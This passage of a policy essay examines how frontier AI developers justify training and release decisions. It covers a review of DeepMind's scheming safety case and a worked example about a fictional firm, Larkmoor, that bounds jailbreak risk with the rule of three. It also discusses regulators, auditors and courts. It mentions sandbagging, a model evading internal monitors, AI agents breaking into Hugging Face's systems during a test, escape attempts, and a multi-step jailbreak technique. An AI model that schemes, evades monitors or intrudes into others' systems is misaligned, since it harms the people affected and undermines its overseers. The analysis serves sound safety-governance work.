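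DeepMind also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They then disputed the first step of DeepMind's argument, which was that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. One of their counterexamples was a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike issued in July 2024, which involved no stealth but crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The other was the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 when faulty code sent over four million orders in 45 minutes.

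Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it is weaker support than the CrowdStrike case. Both were accidents, so DeepMind could narrow its premise to deliberate harm, but that would not fix the argument, because a scheming model could make a single bad change that looked like an honest mistake. The model would need access to an important system, and the usual checks would have to fail once. DeepMind had not described those checks in enough detail for anyone to judge how likely that was. It labelled its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph drawing an analogy with human employees.

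The second step, on the tests, was stronger. The reviewers thought the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the broader claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. They made the same distinction for situational awareness. One reason for doubt was that DeepMind had not ruled out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test.

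DeepMind listed several weaknesses in its argument but concluded that the safety case would hold in the near future. That is more candid than most corporate documents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also candid about its uncertainty in *Baltimore Gas*, but it explained why the uncertainty was too small to affect a licence. DeepMind did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. It also did not say what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument, although developers deliberately improve situational awareness because it makes a model more useful. The EU Code, published two months later, requires developers to state in the model report what kind of behaviour would invalidate their argument.

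The safety case did not compare deployment with its alternatives. The argument was that the model could not cause severe harm, and if that is true, a delay or narrower use would prevent none. But the alternatives become important if a reader doubts the argument. DeepMind could have answered much of the criticism by restricting the model to teams without access to critical systems, or by explaining why it had not.

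The exchange with outsiders was also limited. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers worked mostly from public documents. Their review appeared in April 2026, about a year after the release, so it could improve the next safety case but not influence the decision. The reviewers made a good case that the gaps reflected the state of the field more than any fault specific to DeepMind, which had disclosed more than most developers would have.

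### Safety cases written after the design is finished

Engineers in older industries have a more general complaint about how frontier AI uses safety cases. Britain's nuclear industry began using formal safety cases in 1965, and engineers now write them alongside the design, from the start of development until the system goes out of use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found that the researchers who brought the idea to frontier AI mostly use safety cases to justify releasing a model that already exists. Such a case presents the system as safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong.

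They compare this with jet engines. An engine maker tests whether its engine survives a bird strike, but the argument that the engine is safe also depends on hundreds of earlier design decisions. For AI, these might include removing material about weapons from the training data, or declining to build a more capable model whose written reasoning people could no longer follow. A safety case that ignores those choices risks becoming what the field calls "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

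AI developers can reply that they train a model and then find out what it can do, rather than designing its abilities as an engineer designs a turbine blade. Much of the evidence therefore cannot exist until training ends. Some of the researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise also accept that a safety case could cover earlier stages. Clymer and colleagues focus their influential proposal on deployment, but note that developers could adapt it to decisions about whether to continue training.

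The reply is right about the evidence but does not excuse developers from explaining the choices they make before training, such as which data to remove and what result would make them stop. The difference between deciding to train and deciding to release also matters under *Chenery*. A safety case finished after training but before release can be a genuine reason for the release, but not for having trained the model. By then the company has also paid for the training and has a strong incentive to conclude that the product is safe.

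The EU Code partly meets the criticism. Its signatories must run lighter tests at set points during development, and the Code's first example of a safeguard is filtering the training data. They must also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and justify the estimate. A company that took this seriously would have to think about its next model's safeguards before it started training. However, the full justification is due only when the model is ready for the market.

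## What would a deployment decision justified to these standards contain?

No law yet requires a developer to justify a release as fully as a US agency must justify a rule, so an invented example is the simplest way to show what that would involve. The AI company Larkmoor is imaginary, as are its model, figures and letters, but real releases in 2026 raised most of the same problems.

### Larkmoor's four options

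Larkmoor has just trained a model, Lark 4, that is good at attacking software. With its safeguards switched off, Lark 4 wrote working attack code for 14 of 20 recently discovered flaws. The previous model, Lark 3, managed three, and nothing else on the market did better. The company is considering:

- full release, in which anyone can use Lark 4 behind a filter that stops requests that look like preparations for an attack;
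- vetted access, in which only 150 security organisations can use it, behind the same filter, for 60 days;
- blocked release, in which anyone can use Lark 4 but a broader filter passes every request about software security to an older, weaker model;
- holding back, in which only Larkmoor's staff use it.

These options have real counterparts. Anthropic's Fable 5 resembled the blocked release, because it sent cybersecurity requests and most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity block, resembled vetted access. Since a company can combine options in this way, a reviewer could fairly ask whether Larkmoor had considered doing so.

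Before testing began, Larkmoor decided not to open the model to any group if the evidence allowed for more than 100 successful jailbreaks a day, the most its investigators can trace. It also agreed to compare every option on benefits, lost sales and how far it could undo the decision. Its testers then tried 300 jailbreaks against each filter, and none succeeded.

| | Full release | Vetted access | Blocked release | Holding back |
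|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected jailbreak attempts a day | 10 million | 1,000 | 10 million | None from outside |
| Most successes a day that the tests allow | 100,000 | 10 | 100,000 | None from outside |
| Who benefits | Everyone | Defenders, who can repair flaws first | Everyone, except for security work | Staff |
| Sales lost in 60 days | None | $90 million | $10 million | $95 million |
| Can Larkmoor undo it? | It can switch off the model but not recover attack code | The same, but it knows every customer | The same as full release | Yes, unless someone steals the model |

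Larkmoor chooses vetted access. Full release, blocked release, and blocked release combined with vetted access would all exceed the limit. Holding the model back would stay within the limit, but it would deny defenders a tool for finding flaws and teach the company little about how outsiders use the model. Access ends after 60 days unless Larkmoor makes a new decision, with new reasons. Before it decides, the company files the raw test results, its letters from outside evaluators and two staff memos that argue against any release.

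The entries for holding back Lark 4 cover only outsiders. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use their strongest models to automate their own research, with little outside oversight. It proposes that developers disclose such a model's capabilities, what staff use it for, the safeguards and who is responsible. Larkmoor would need to cover the same points, because its staff would keep using Lark 4 under every option.

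### How 300 failed attacks allow 100,000 successes

All 300 attacks failed, but Larkmoor would probably have seen the same result if the filter let through one attack in 1,000. The chance of 300 failures in a row would then be 0.999^300, or 74%. If the filter let through one in 100, the chance would be only about 5%. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests.

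The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* tries with no successes, the upper bound is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 tries. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for medical trials, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which gives 0.99% for 300 tries. Drug regulators expect companies to apply the rule to side effects that did not appear in their trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

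Larkmoor multiplies the bound by the number of comparable attempts it expects each day. For full release, 1% of 10 million is 100,000 a day, and for vetted access, 1% of 1,000 is 10. This calculation is the rational connection between the test result and the choice. Vetted access does not improve the filter, but it exposes it to far fewer attempts. To bring full release within the limit of 100 a day, Larkmoor would have to show that fewer than one attack in 100,000 succeeds, which would take 300,000 failed attacks in testing.

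Larkmoor gives itself a safety margin by using the upper bound instead of the observed zero, and the EU Code of Practice also requires such a margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers often leave these margins out.

However, the true number of successes could be lower than this upper bound, or even zero, and someone who gets attack code out of a model may not go on to attack anyone. Larkmoor could defend a wider release with other evidence. For example, if a separate monitor caught 99.9% of the sessions that got past the filter, the bound would fall from 100,000 to 100. The company would have to test the monitor on sessions that had already beaten the filter, because someone skilled enough to beat the filter may well beat the monitor too.

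Developers depend on several safeguards in this way. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for the previous model. At that rate, 850,000 of every 10 million similar requests would get past the model's own refusals. The case for releasing Astra therefore rests heavily on the classifiers and monitoring behind the model.

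The table also shows that a test can't rank two filters if both stop every attack. The broader filter is probably safer, since it diverts every security question, but both filters stopped all 300 attacks and so have the same upper bound on their failure rate. Larkmoor needs a harder test to measure the difference.

### Why real attackers do better than test attacks

The 1% bound holds only if the test attacks were independent and resembled the attacks that the filter will face. Suppose the testers knew six techniques and wrote 50 variations of each. If variations of one technique tend to succeed or fail together, Larkmoor has run closer to six tests than 300, and for six tests the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39%.

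Real attackers also try again. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers repeated harmful requests verbatim. The attack succeeded for 100% of the requests when they counted every answer without a refusal as a success, and for 50% when another AI model judged what the answers contained. So one refusal does not show that a model will refuse next time, and the measured success rate depends greatly on how answers are scored. If each try has a one in 1,000 chance of success, a person who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

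Published jailbreaks can be a poor test as well. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, found that the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% when testers added jailbreaks to their prompts. Three of the models, however, gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain prompts. The developer of such a model could learn less from thousands of known jailbreaks than from plain prompts.

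When a medical trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to Larkmoor's results. Its testers looked for two weeks, but attackers will have as long as the model is available. Attackers can also share what works, so a technique that succeeds once can succeed thousands of times by the next day.

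Outsiders quickly look beyond what a developer has tested, as they did with Anthropic's Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic reported that a public bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. It also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the June export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that jailbreak was narrow, so it did not disprove Anthropic's claim, which covered only universal ones. But it was enough to make the government act within three days of the release.

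Larkmoor can therefore claim only that single-message attacks of the kinds its testers tried rarely succeed, not that the filter will stop new techniques or attacks spread over a long session.

### Answering an outside evaluator

Larkmoor gave an outside evaluator early access to Lark 4, and received this objection:

> All 300 of your attacks were single messages. We split the work into harmless-looking steps over a long session, and 3 of our 60 attempts produced working attack code.

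This objection meets the test for a significant comment because, if it is correct, Larkmoor would have to change its decision. The evaluator's success rate is 5%, and the 95% upper bound on it is about 12%. At 1,000 attempts a day that allows about 120 successes, so even vetted access would exceed the limit. Here is an inadequate answer:

> We thank the evaluator for this valuable work. No safeguard is perfect, which is why we use several layers of protection. We considered the finding carefully and remain confident that Lark 4 is ready for vetted users.

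Larkmoor could send this reply to any critic of any model. It does not address whether the evaluator is right, or whether the 1% bound still applies. An adequate answer is not much longer:

> The evaluator is right that our tests did not cover long sessions. We checked the three transcripts and agree that the code works. Based on this result, there could be about 120 successes a day among 150 organisations, which is above our limit of 100. We will start with 50 organisations instead. We expect about 330 attempts a day from them, which could lead to about 40 successes. The evaluator advised us to wait for a monitor that reads whole sessions. We disagree, because our staff can read every session from 50 organisations, and we need real sessions to build the monitor. If we find more than 40 successes in a day, we will suspend access that day.

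The evaluator may still think Larkmoor should wait, but anyone can now check the company's reasoning and, later, whether staff read the sessions. Larkmoor will also have to test again when it adds the monitor, because risk management standards call for a new assessment after each new safeguard, as Ziosi and colleagues note.

Anthropic's reply to the Amazon finding addresses the substance of the objection. The company tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including a competitor's, could identify the same software flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. On that evidence, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and conceded that it would interrupt harmless coding work more often.

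The reply has two limits. The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, so readers can infer little from it about the next one. Anthropic also judged the seriousness of the bypass largely from its own tests, although it reported that government researchers had tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. It then proposed scoring future jailbreaks on how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others can find them. A developer that agreed such criteria before launch would find it harder to play down a bypass afterwards.

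### Where a weak record fails

Larkmoor could have published something much shorter:

> Lark 4 resisted all 300 attacks in testing. A competitor is about to launch a similar model. Our layered safeguards make the remaining risk negligible, and we are releasing Lark 4 to everyone today.

This version has all four faults White listed in the seatbelt case. The competitor's launch is not among the factors Larkmoor had agreed to consider. It could have been relevant to the benefits or risks, for instance if the competitor's model would give attackers the same help anyway, but Larkmoor doesn't argue this. Because Larkmoor chose its own factors, a reviewer can hold it to them only if it wrote them down before seeing the results.

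The short version also omits important aspects of the problem. It leaves out the number of attacks the filter will face, which accounts for the entire difference between 10 successful attacks a day and 100,000. It also leaves out the other three options, much as the road-safety regulator left out airbags.

The first sentence runs counter to the evidence, because the evaluator's three successes were in the file. A developer can avoid this fault by publishing the unfavorable evidence and explaining why it went ahead. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI explained that these tests were mostly artificial, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than the earlier model. That is a real reason, but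 OpenAI also listed monitoring among the safeguards for the release, and the overview does not estimate how much weaker this safeguard had become.

Finally, calling the risk negligible is implausible when the company's own test results allow for 100,000 successes a day. This fault is hard to establish, though. If Larkmoor had chosen blocked release and supported it with good evidence about a second safeguard, a reviewer who preferred vetted access would have had to accept the choice.

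The longer record also has a weakness, because Larkmoor based its limit of 100 a day on how many cases its staff can trace, not on how much harm 100 successes could do. If a single success could shut down a hospital, the limit is too high. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation a government regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. They add that justifying a release in safety-critical industries often includes showing that the risk could not reasonably be reduced further beforehand. Larkmoor's reply to the evaluator partly does this by explaining why the company did not wait for the monitor.

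### Does the person who signs understand the decision?

An executive could sign a good record without understanding it. The law does little to prevent this, because *Overton Park* largely protects officials who recorded their findings from questions about their thinking. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose making understanding something an auditor can assess. They worry that developers decide too quickly, and that a polished safety case no longer proves that anyone understood it.

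Under this method, the company's experts first write an "Understanding Basis", which explains why the company knows enough to make this decision. It contains the safety case, the evidence for it, a comparison with practice in other fields and a list of the simplifications the experts used. Some simplifications are false but useful, and the experts must argue that each is "true enough" for the purpose. One example is Larkmoor's assumption that test attacks resemble real ones, which may be true enough for 50 organisations whose sessions staff will read but clearly isn't for 10 million attempts a day.

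The decision-maker then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement". It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why the company is making this decision rather than another. If the last part is wrong, the other parts may be sound but address the wrong question. The decision-maker should be able to reason through each part, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. For example, Larkmoor's chief executive should be able to work out without help how a tenfold increase in attacks would affect the bound.

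The decision-maker may rely on experts, but must explain why that trust is justified. The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. Larkmoor's chief executive may not know how the filter works internally, which is harmless if only its test results matter. But the decision does depend on why the testers thought their 300 attacks were representative. If the chief executive cannot explain that, they must find out, justify relying on someone who knows, or not go ahead.

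Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the experts and the decision-maker. RobotCorp first planned to give its staff Google's Gemini 2.5 for general use, relying on DeepMind's safety case about scheming. The team found objections to that safety case that it could not resolve, so it narrowed the plan to a coding agent for the product developers. There wasn't enough evidence to justify even that, so the final decision was only whether to invest in more controls and tests. Developing the justification changed the decision, which is what a duty to give reasons should do.

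The trial is weaker evidence that anyone can measure an executive's understanding. The team devised tests for decision-makers but did not run them, so nobody knows whether the tests would catch a well-coached executive. Team members did find gaps in their own understanding when they drafted the statements, even though they had helped write the safety case. The method also does not settle how far a chief executive may rely on a chain of other people's understanding, running from the technology chief to the head of research to the engineers.

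### Deciding to train a model that does not exist yet

Larkmoor now wants to train Lark 5 with five times as much computing power. It cannot test a model that does not exist, so its evidence is a forecast. As in *Baltimore Gas*, a reviewer could accept a forecast if the company was open about the uncertainty, and could insist that the company justify the things it does control. Larkmoor's record might contain:

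- a forecast that Lark 5 will solve 17 to 20 of the 20 attack tasks, with a 30% chance that it can carry out a whole attack unaided;
- the basis for the forecast, which is that Lark 2 solved none, Lark 3 solved three and Lark 4 solved 14, and a warning that three models make a short trend;
- conditions for starting, such as isolated computers, a harder test and a safety officer who can stop the run without asking anyone;
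- stopping conditions, such as any successful unaided attack in tests that Larkmoor repeats after each fifth of the training;
- a date three months ahead on which the decision lapses, and findings that would reopen it sooner, such as a result outside the forecast or a serious jailbreak of Lark 4.

The harder test is essential because a model that solves all 20 tasks might be slightly or vastly better than Lark 4. OpenAI faced this problem when Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to write attacks. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

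The EU Code requires forecasts and mid-development tests, which would supply parts of such a record. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies can give the forecasts as date ranges or probabilities, with their assumptions and uncertainties, and can schedule the tests by computing power, elapsed time or stage of development.

The rule of three applies during training too. Suppose Lark 5 never tries to escape from its isolated computers in 300 tests. The upper bound on its escape rate is then about 1%, which would still allow 20,000 attempts over 2 million training tasks. Larkmoor therefore cannot justify the run by the tests alone. It also needs monitoring that can catch an attempt and staff who will stop the run when one is caught.

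Nobody yet knows what the filter would have to stop, so Larkmoor cannot justify releasing Lark 5 in advance and can justify only the next step. Barrett and colleagues reached a similar view when they applied their method to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. They wrote that when the future is that uncertain, a decision-maker may need to be able to recover from a wrong step and find the next one. Larkmoor can recover from a training run by stopping it, unless someone has already stolen the model or put it to work inside the company.

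On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unfinished, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. After only a few days of tests, it paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The pause was a well-justified response to preliminary evidence because OpenAI named the threshold, admitted its uncertainty and tied the pause to a condition.

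OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. By then the company had also dealt with an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behave as intended. It had also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false, they were to pause the activity.

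The 30-minute rule is a good stopping condition because an auditor could check the logs to see whether staff followed it. The condition for restarting the largest run was much vaguer, because OpenAI did not specify what evidence would be enough. On 1 September it announced that it had restarted a large run, apparently the same one, on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It also published encouraging results from tests that tempted models to break into nearby systems. The previous model tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI did not say that these results were its reason for restarting, and the text of the announcement does not give the number of tests, which a reader would need to calculate an upper bound on Astra's rate.

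OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had good reason to update a document that predated models like Astra. But a company that changes its criteria while a decision is pending should state which version it applied. OpenAI did this for Astra's release, which it judged under the existing framework. For the training run, it cited new requirements that it had described only in general terms.

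## Who could review a developer's reasons, and with what consequences?

Larkmoor's record would achieve little if nobody outside the company could read it, test it and act on what they found. A government regulator could do this, either by deciding on each release itself or by judging the developer's case. Outside auditors or courts could do it instead. The choice of reviewer affects who can start a review and what a company stands to lose if its reasons are bad.

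| | Regulator decides | Regulator judges the developer's case | Outside auditor | Court reviews the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | Mainly a developer whose model the regulator refuses | The developer, and staff who report problems | Nobody has a right to | Anyone who meets the court's test for suing |
| What the reviewer sees | The application; in court, the regulator's record | The developer's case and what examiners find inside the company | Whatever the company agrees to show | Documents and testimony that the court makes the parties produce |
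| How long it takes | Weeks or months before release, and longer in court | Mostly alongside development | Continuous, with no delay to release | Weeks for a temporary order, often years for a judgment |
| After a failure | No release, or a cancelled approval | A penalty, an order to fix the problem or a halt | A critical report | An order to stop or change the practice |

### A regulator that decides on each release

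The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) binds agencies, not companies. Under a licensing system, however, a regulator would decide whether a developer could release an AI system, so the APA would apply to that decision. A developer could then challenge a refusal in court, as the e-cigarette companies did.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compared this kind of licensing with the systems for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. They concluded that Congress would have to pass a statute to create it, since courts are reluctant to find major new powers in old laws. They also advised lawmakers to specify when a developer becomes entitled to proceed with a model. That point matters because the Constitution guarantees a fair procedure mainly to people who could lose something they already have a right to.

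People who fear a model would find it harder to sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a challenge by anti-abortion doctors to Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decisions that had made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. It did so because the doctors did not prescribe the drug and could not show that the decisions had harmed them. A lawsuit by someone who objects that an approved AI model might help a stranger make a pathogen would be thrown out for the same reason. The regulator would have to defend its refusals in court far more often than its approvals, which could make it too willing to approve. Politics may have the opposite effect, because the public blames officials more for a disaster they allowed than for a useful product they delayed.

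In 2026 US developers faced some of the effects of licensing without the reasons a licensing agency would give. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval for AI, called the government's voluntary reviews and export controls a disguised licensing system, in some ways worse than a formal one. The FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. When export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for weeks, outsiders did not learn what had made it too dangerous or what would make it safe enough.

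In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups argued that Congress needs to see the White House's unpublished review framework while drafting its own rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described a reported 30-day review window, during which the developer's employees would have only limited access to the model. If that is accurate, the framework covers internal use, which most other rules barely address.

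### A regulator that judges the developer's own case

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Britain responded with regulations in 1992 that require the operator of an offshore platform to explain in a safety case why the platform is safe. The operator may not run the platform until the regulator accepts the case. The operator writes the case because it knows the platform best, and the regulator looks for gaps.

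Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, gave a reason to treat AI similarly. Regulators have limited expertise and would struggle to write detailed rules for such a fast-changing technology, but they are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles, closely oversee how developers apply them, and add specific rules as knowledge improves. Their approach works only if regulators quickly hire people who can tell a sound case from one that is merely well written.

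The EU Code of Practice goes part of the way, but a company that has sent its report can release the model without waiting for approval. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for US law, is stricter. It covers developers that use at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Each would publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for every listed risk and why those tests are sufficient. Government examiners, working much as the Federal Reserve's supervisors do in the largest banks, would then ask two things:

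- whether the company follows its framework;
- whether the framework is good enough.

Private firms could eventually help answer the first question, but only the government would answer the second. That division makes sense because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly.

If the company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI's plan would halt further development or deployment until they resolved the dispute. An official could then stop a product just by disagreeing, so the regulator should also have to give its reasons promptly. The plan would bar lowering the minimum standards once set. This would protect them from lobbying but make a mistaken standard hard to correct, although ARI does allow looser technical requirements if the public's safety margin stays the same.

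Outsiders would have little part in reviewing a developer's reasons. Developers would file their disclosures on automated AI research confidentially, and the public would get only an annual summary, so most complaints would have to come from employees, whom the plan would protect.

### Outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements.

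In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord also gives auditors a narrow task. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), they assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could truthfully report that all of a model's controls work even if the company should not have released the model. To review the reasons for a release, the auditor would also need to see the alternatives the company considered, the objections it received and the limits it set in advance.

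Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that has reviewed its risk reports, goes further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company said it cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, but evaluators would see that evidence and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company cannot veto their reports.

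In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

A dispute over one number shows what such access can achieve. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's statement was accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to the threshold, and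 only someone with the private figures could have noticed. The public still cannot check METR's calculation against the underlying evidence.

SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) answers no, noting that METR has few staff, some with close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI developers' employees. Gyges also objected that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The promise not to veto reports, made a month later, meets part of this criticism, but METR still depends on the company for access. Financial auditors faced a similar problem. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The White House accord includes no comparable measures.

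### Suing the companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a state court in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that the complaint calls five practices unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence. When Bot Mutiny published its report on 13 November, no company had filed a response and no judge had ruled.

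The nonprofits use the companies' own warnings as evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and alleges that the companies have "no realistic plan to prevent the continued harm caused by their technology".

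A company that expects its warnings to be quoted against it in a legal complaint has a reason to stop publishing them. A law on AI developers could counter this by treating the disclosure of doubts as a sign of care, as the Supreme Court did in *Baltimore Gas*, and by making it a violation to conceal them.

The nonprofits may find it easier to sue in state court than in federal court. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending its own resources to counter the practice, as long as the spending is separate from the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in the mifepristone case, writing that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing".

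If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could obtain internal emails and question executives under oath, which would reveal more than most agency records do. But the *Chenery* rule against after-the-fact justifications would not apply, because the judge would decide whether the practice is lawful, not whether the company explained it properly at the time. The companies could therefore defend an old release with new experts and new reasons.

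California courts can also decline to hear unfair-competition claims that would require them to act as regulators, and they may well do so if asked to halt frontier AI development. A narrower claim might fare better, such as one that a company violated California's transparency law by breaking its published safety framework. Courts have often let private plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce statutes that give them no right to sue, unless the legislature ruled this out. It is not yet clear whether they would do so here, because the transparency law leaves its penalties to the Attorney General.

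### How courts review company boards

Courts already review some company decisions under a much gentler test, the business judgment rule. They presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues has to overcome that presumption. Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, do not normally ask whether the decision was wise.

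*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the best-known case in which directors lost this protection. Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar leasing company Trans Union, arranged its sale to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, well above the market price of about $38. The board approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after hearing Van Gorkom speak for 20 minutes. The directors had no valuation study and had not read the agreement, which Van Gorkom signed that evening. The Delaware Supreme Court held by three votes to two that they had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves. The price may have been good, but the directors had no adequate basis for knowing that.

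The ruling resembles hard look review, because a board that decides without considering the evidence loses the court's deference. But directors do not have to publish reasons, compare alternatives or answer critics. In 1986 Delaware let companies exempt their directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies did so.

The rule also protects shareholders rather than the people a release might harm. A board could study the evidence thoroughly, conclude that a release would be profitable but dangerous to people outside the company, and still satisfy its duty of care to the company.

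Anthropic and the main OpenAI company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. They must normally hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. Someone harmed by a model could not sue under this law unless they also owned enough shares.

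Delaware courts expect boards to watch for serious dangers. In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The White House accord's board committees could therefore matter in court, since directors who receive an auditor's warnings cannot later claim they didn't know about them.

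### Free speech

A law that makes companies explain their releases could violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can fairly easily require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services. Courts are stricter with laws that require businesses to state opinions.

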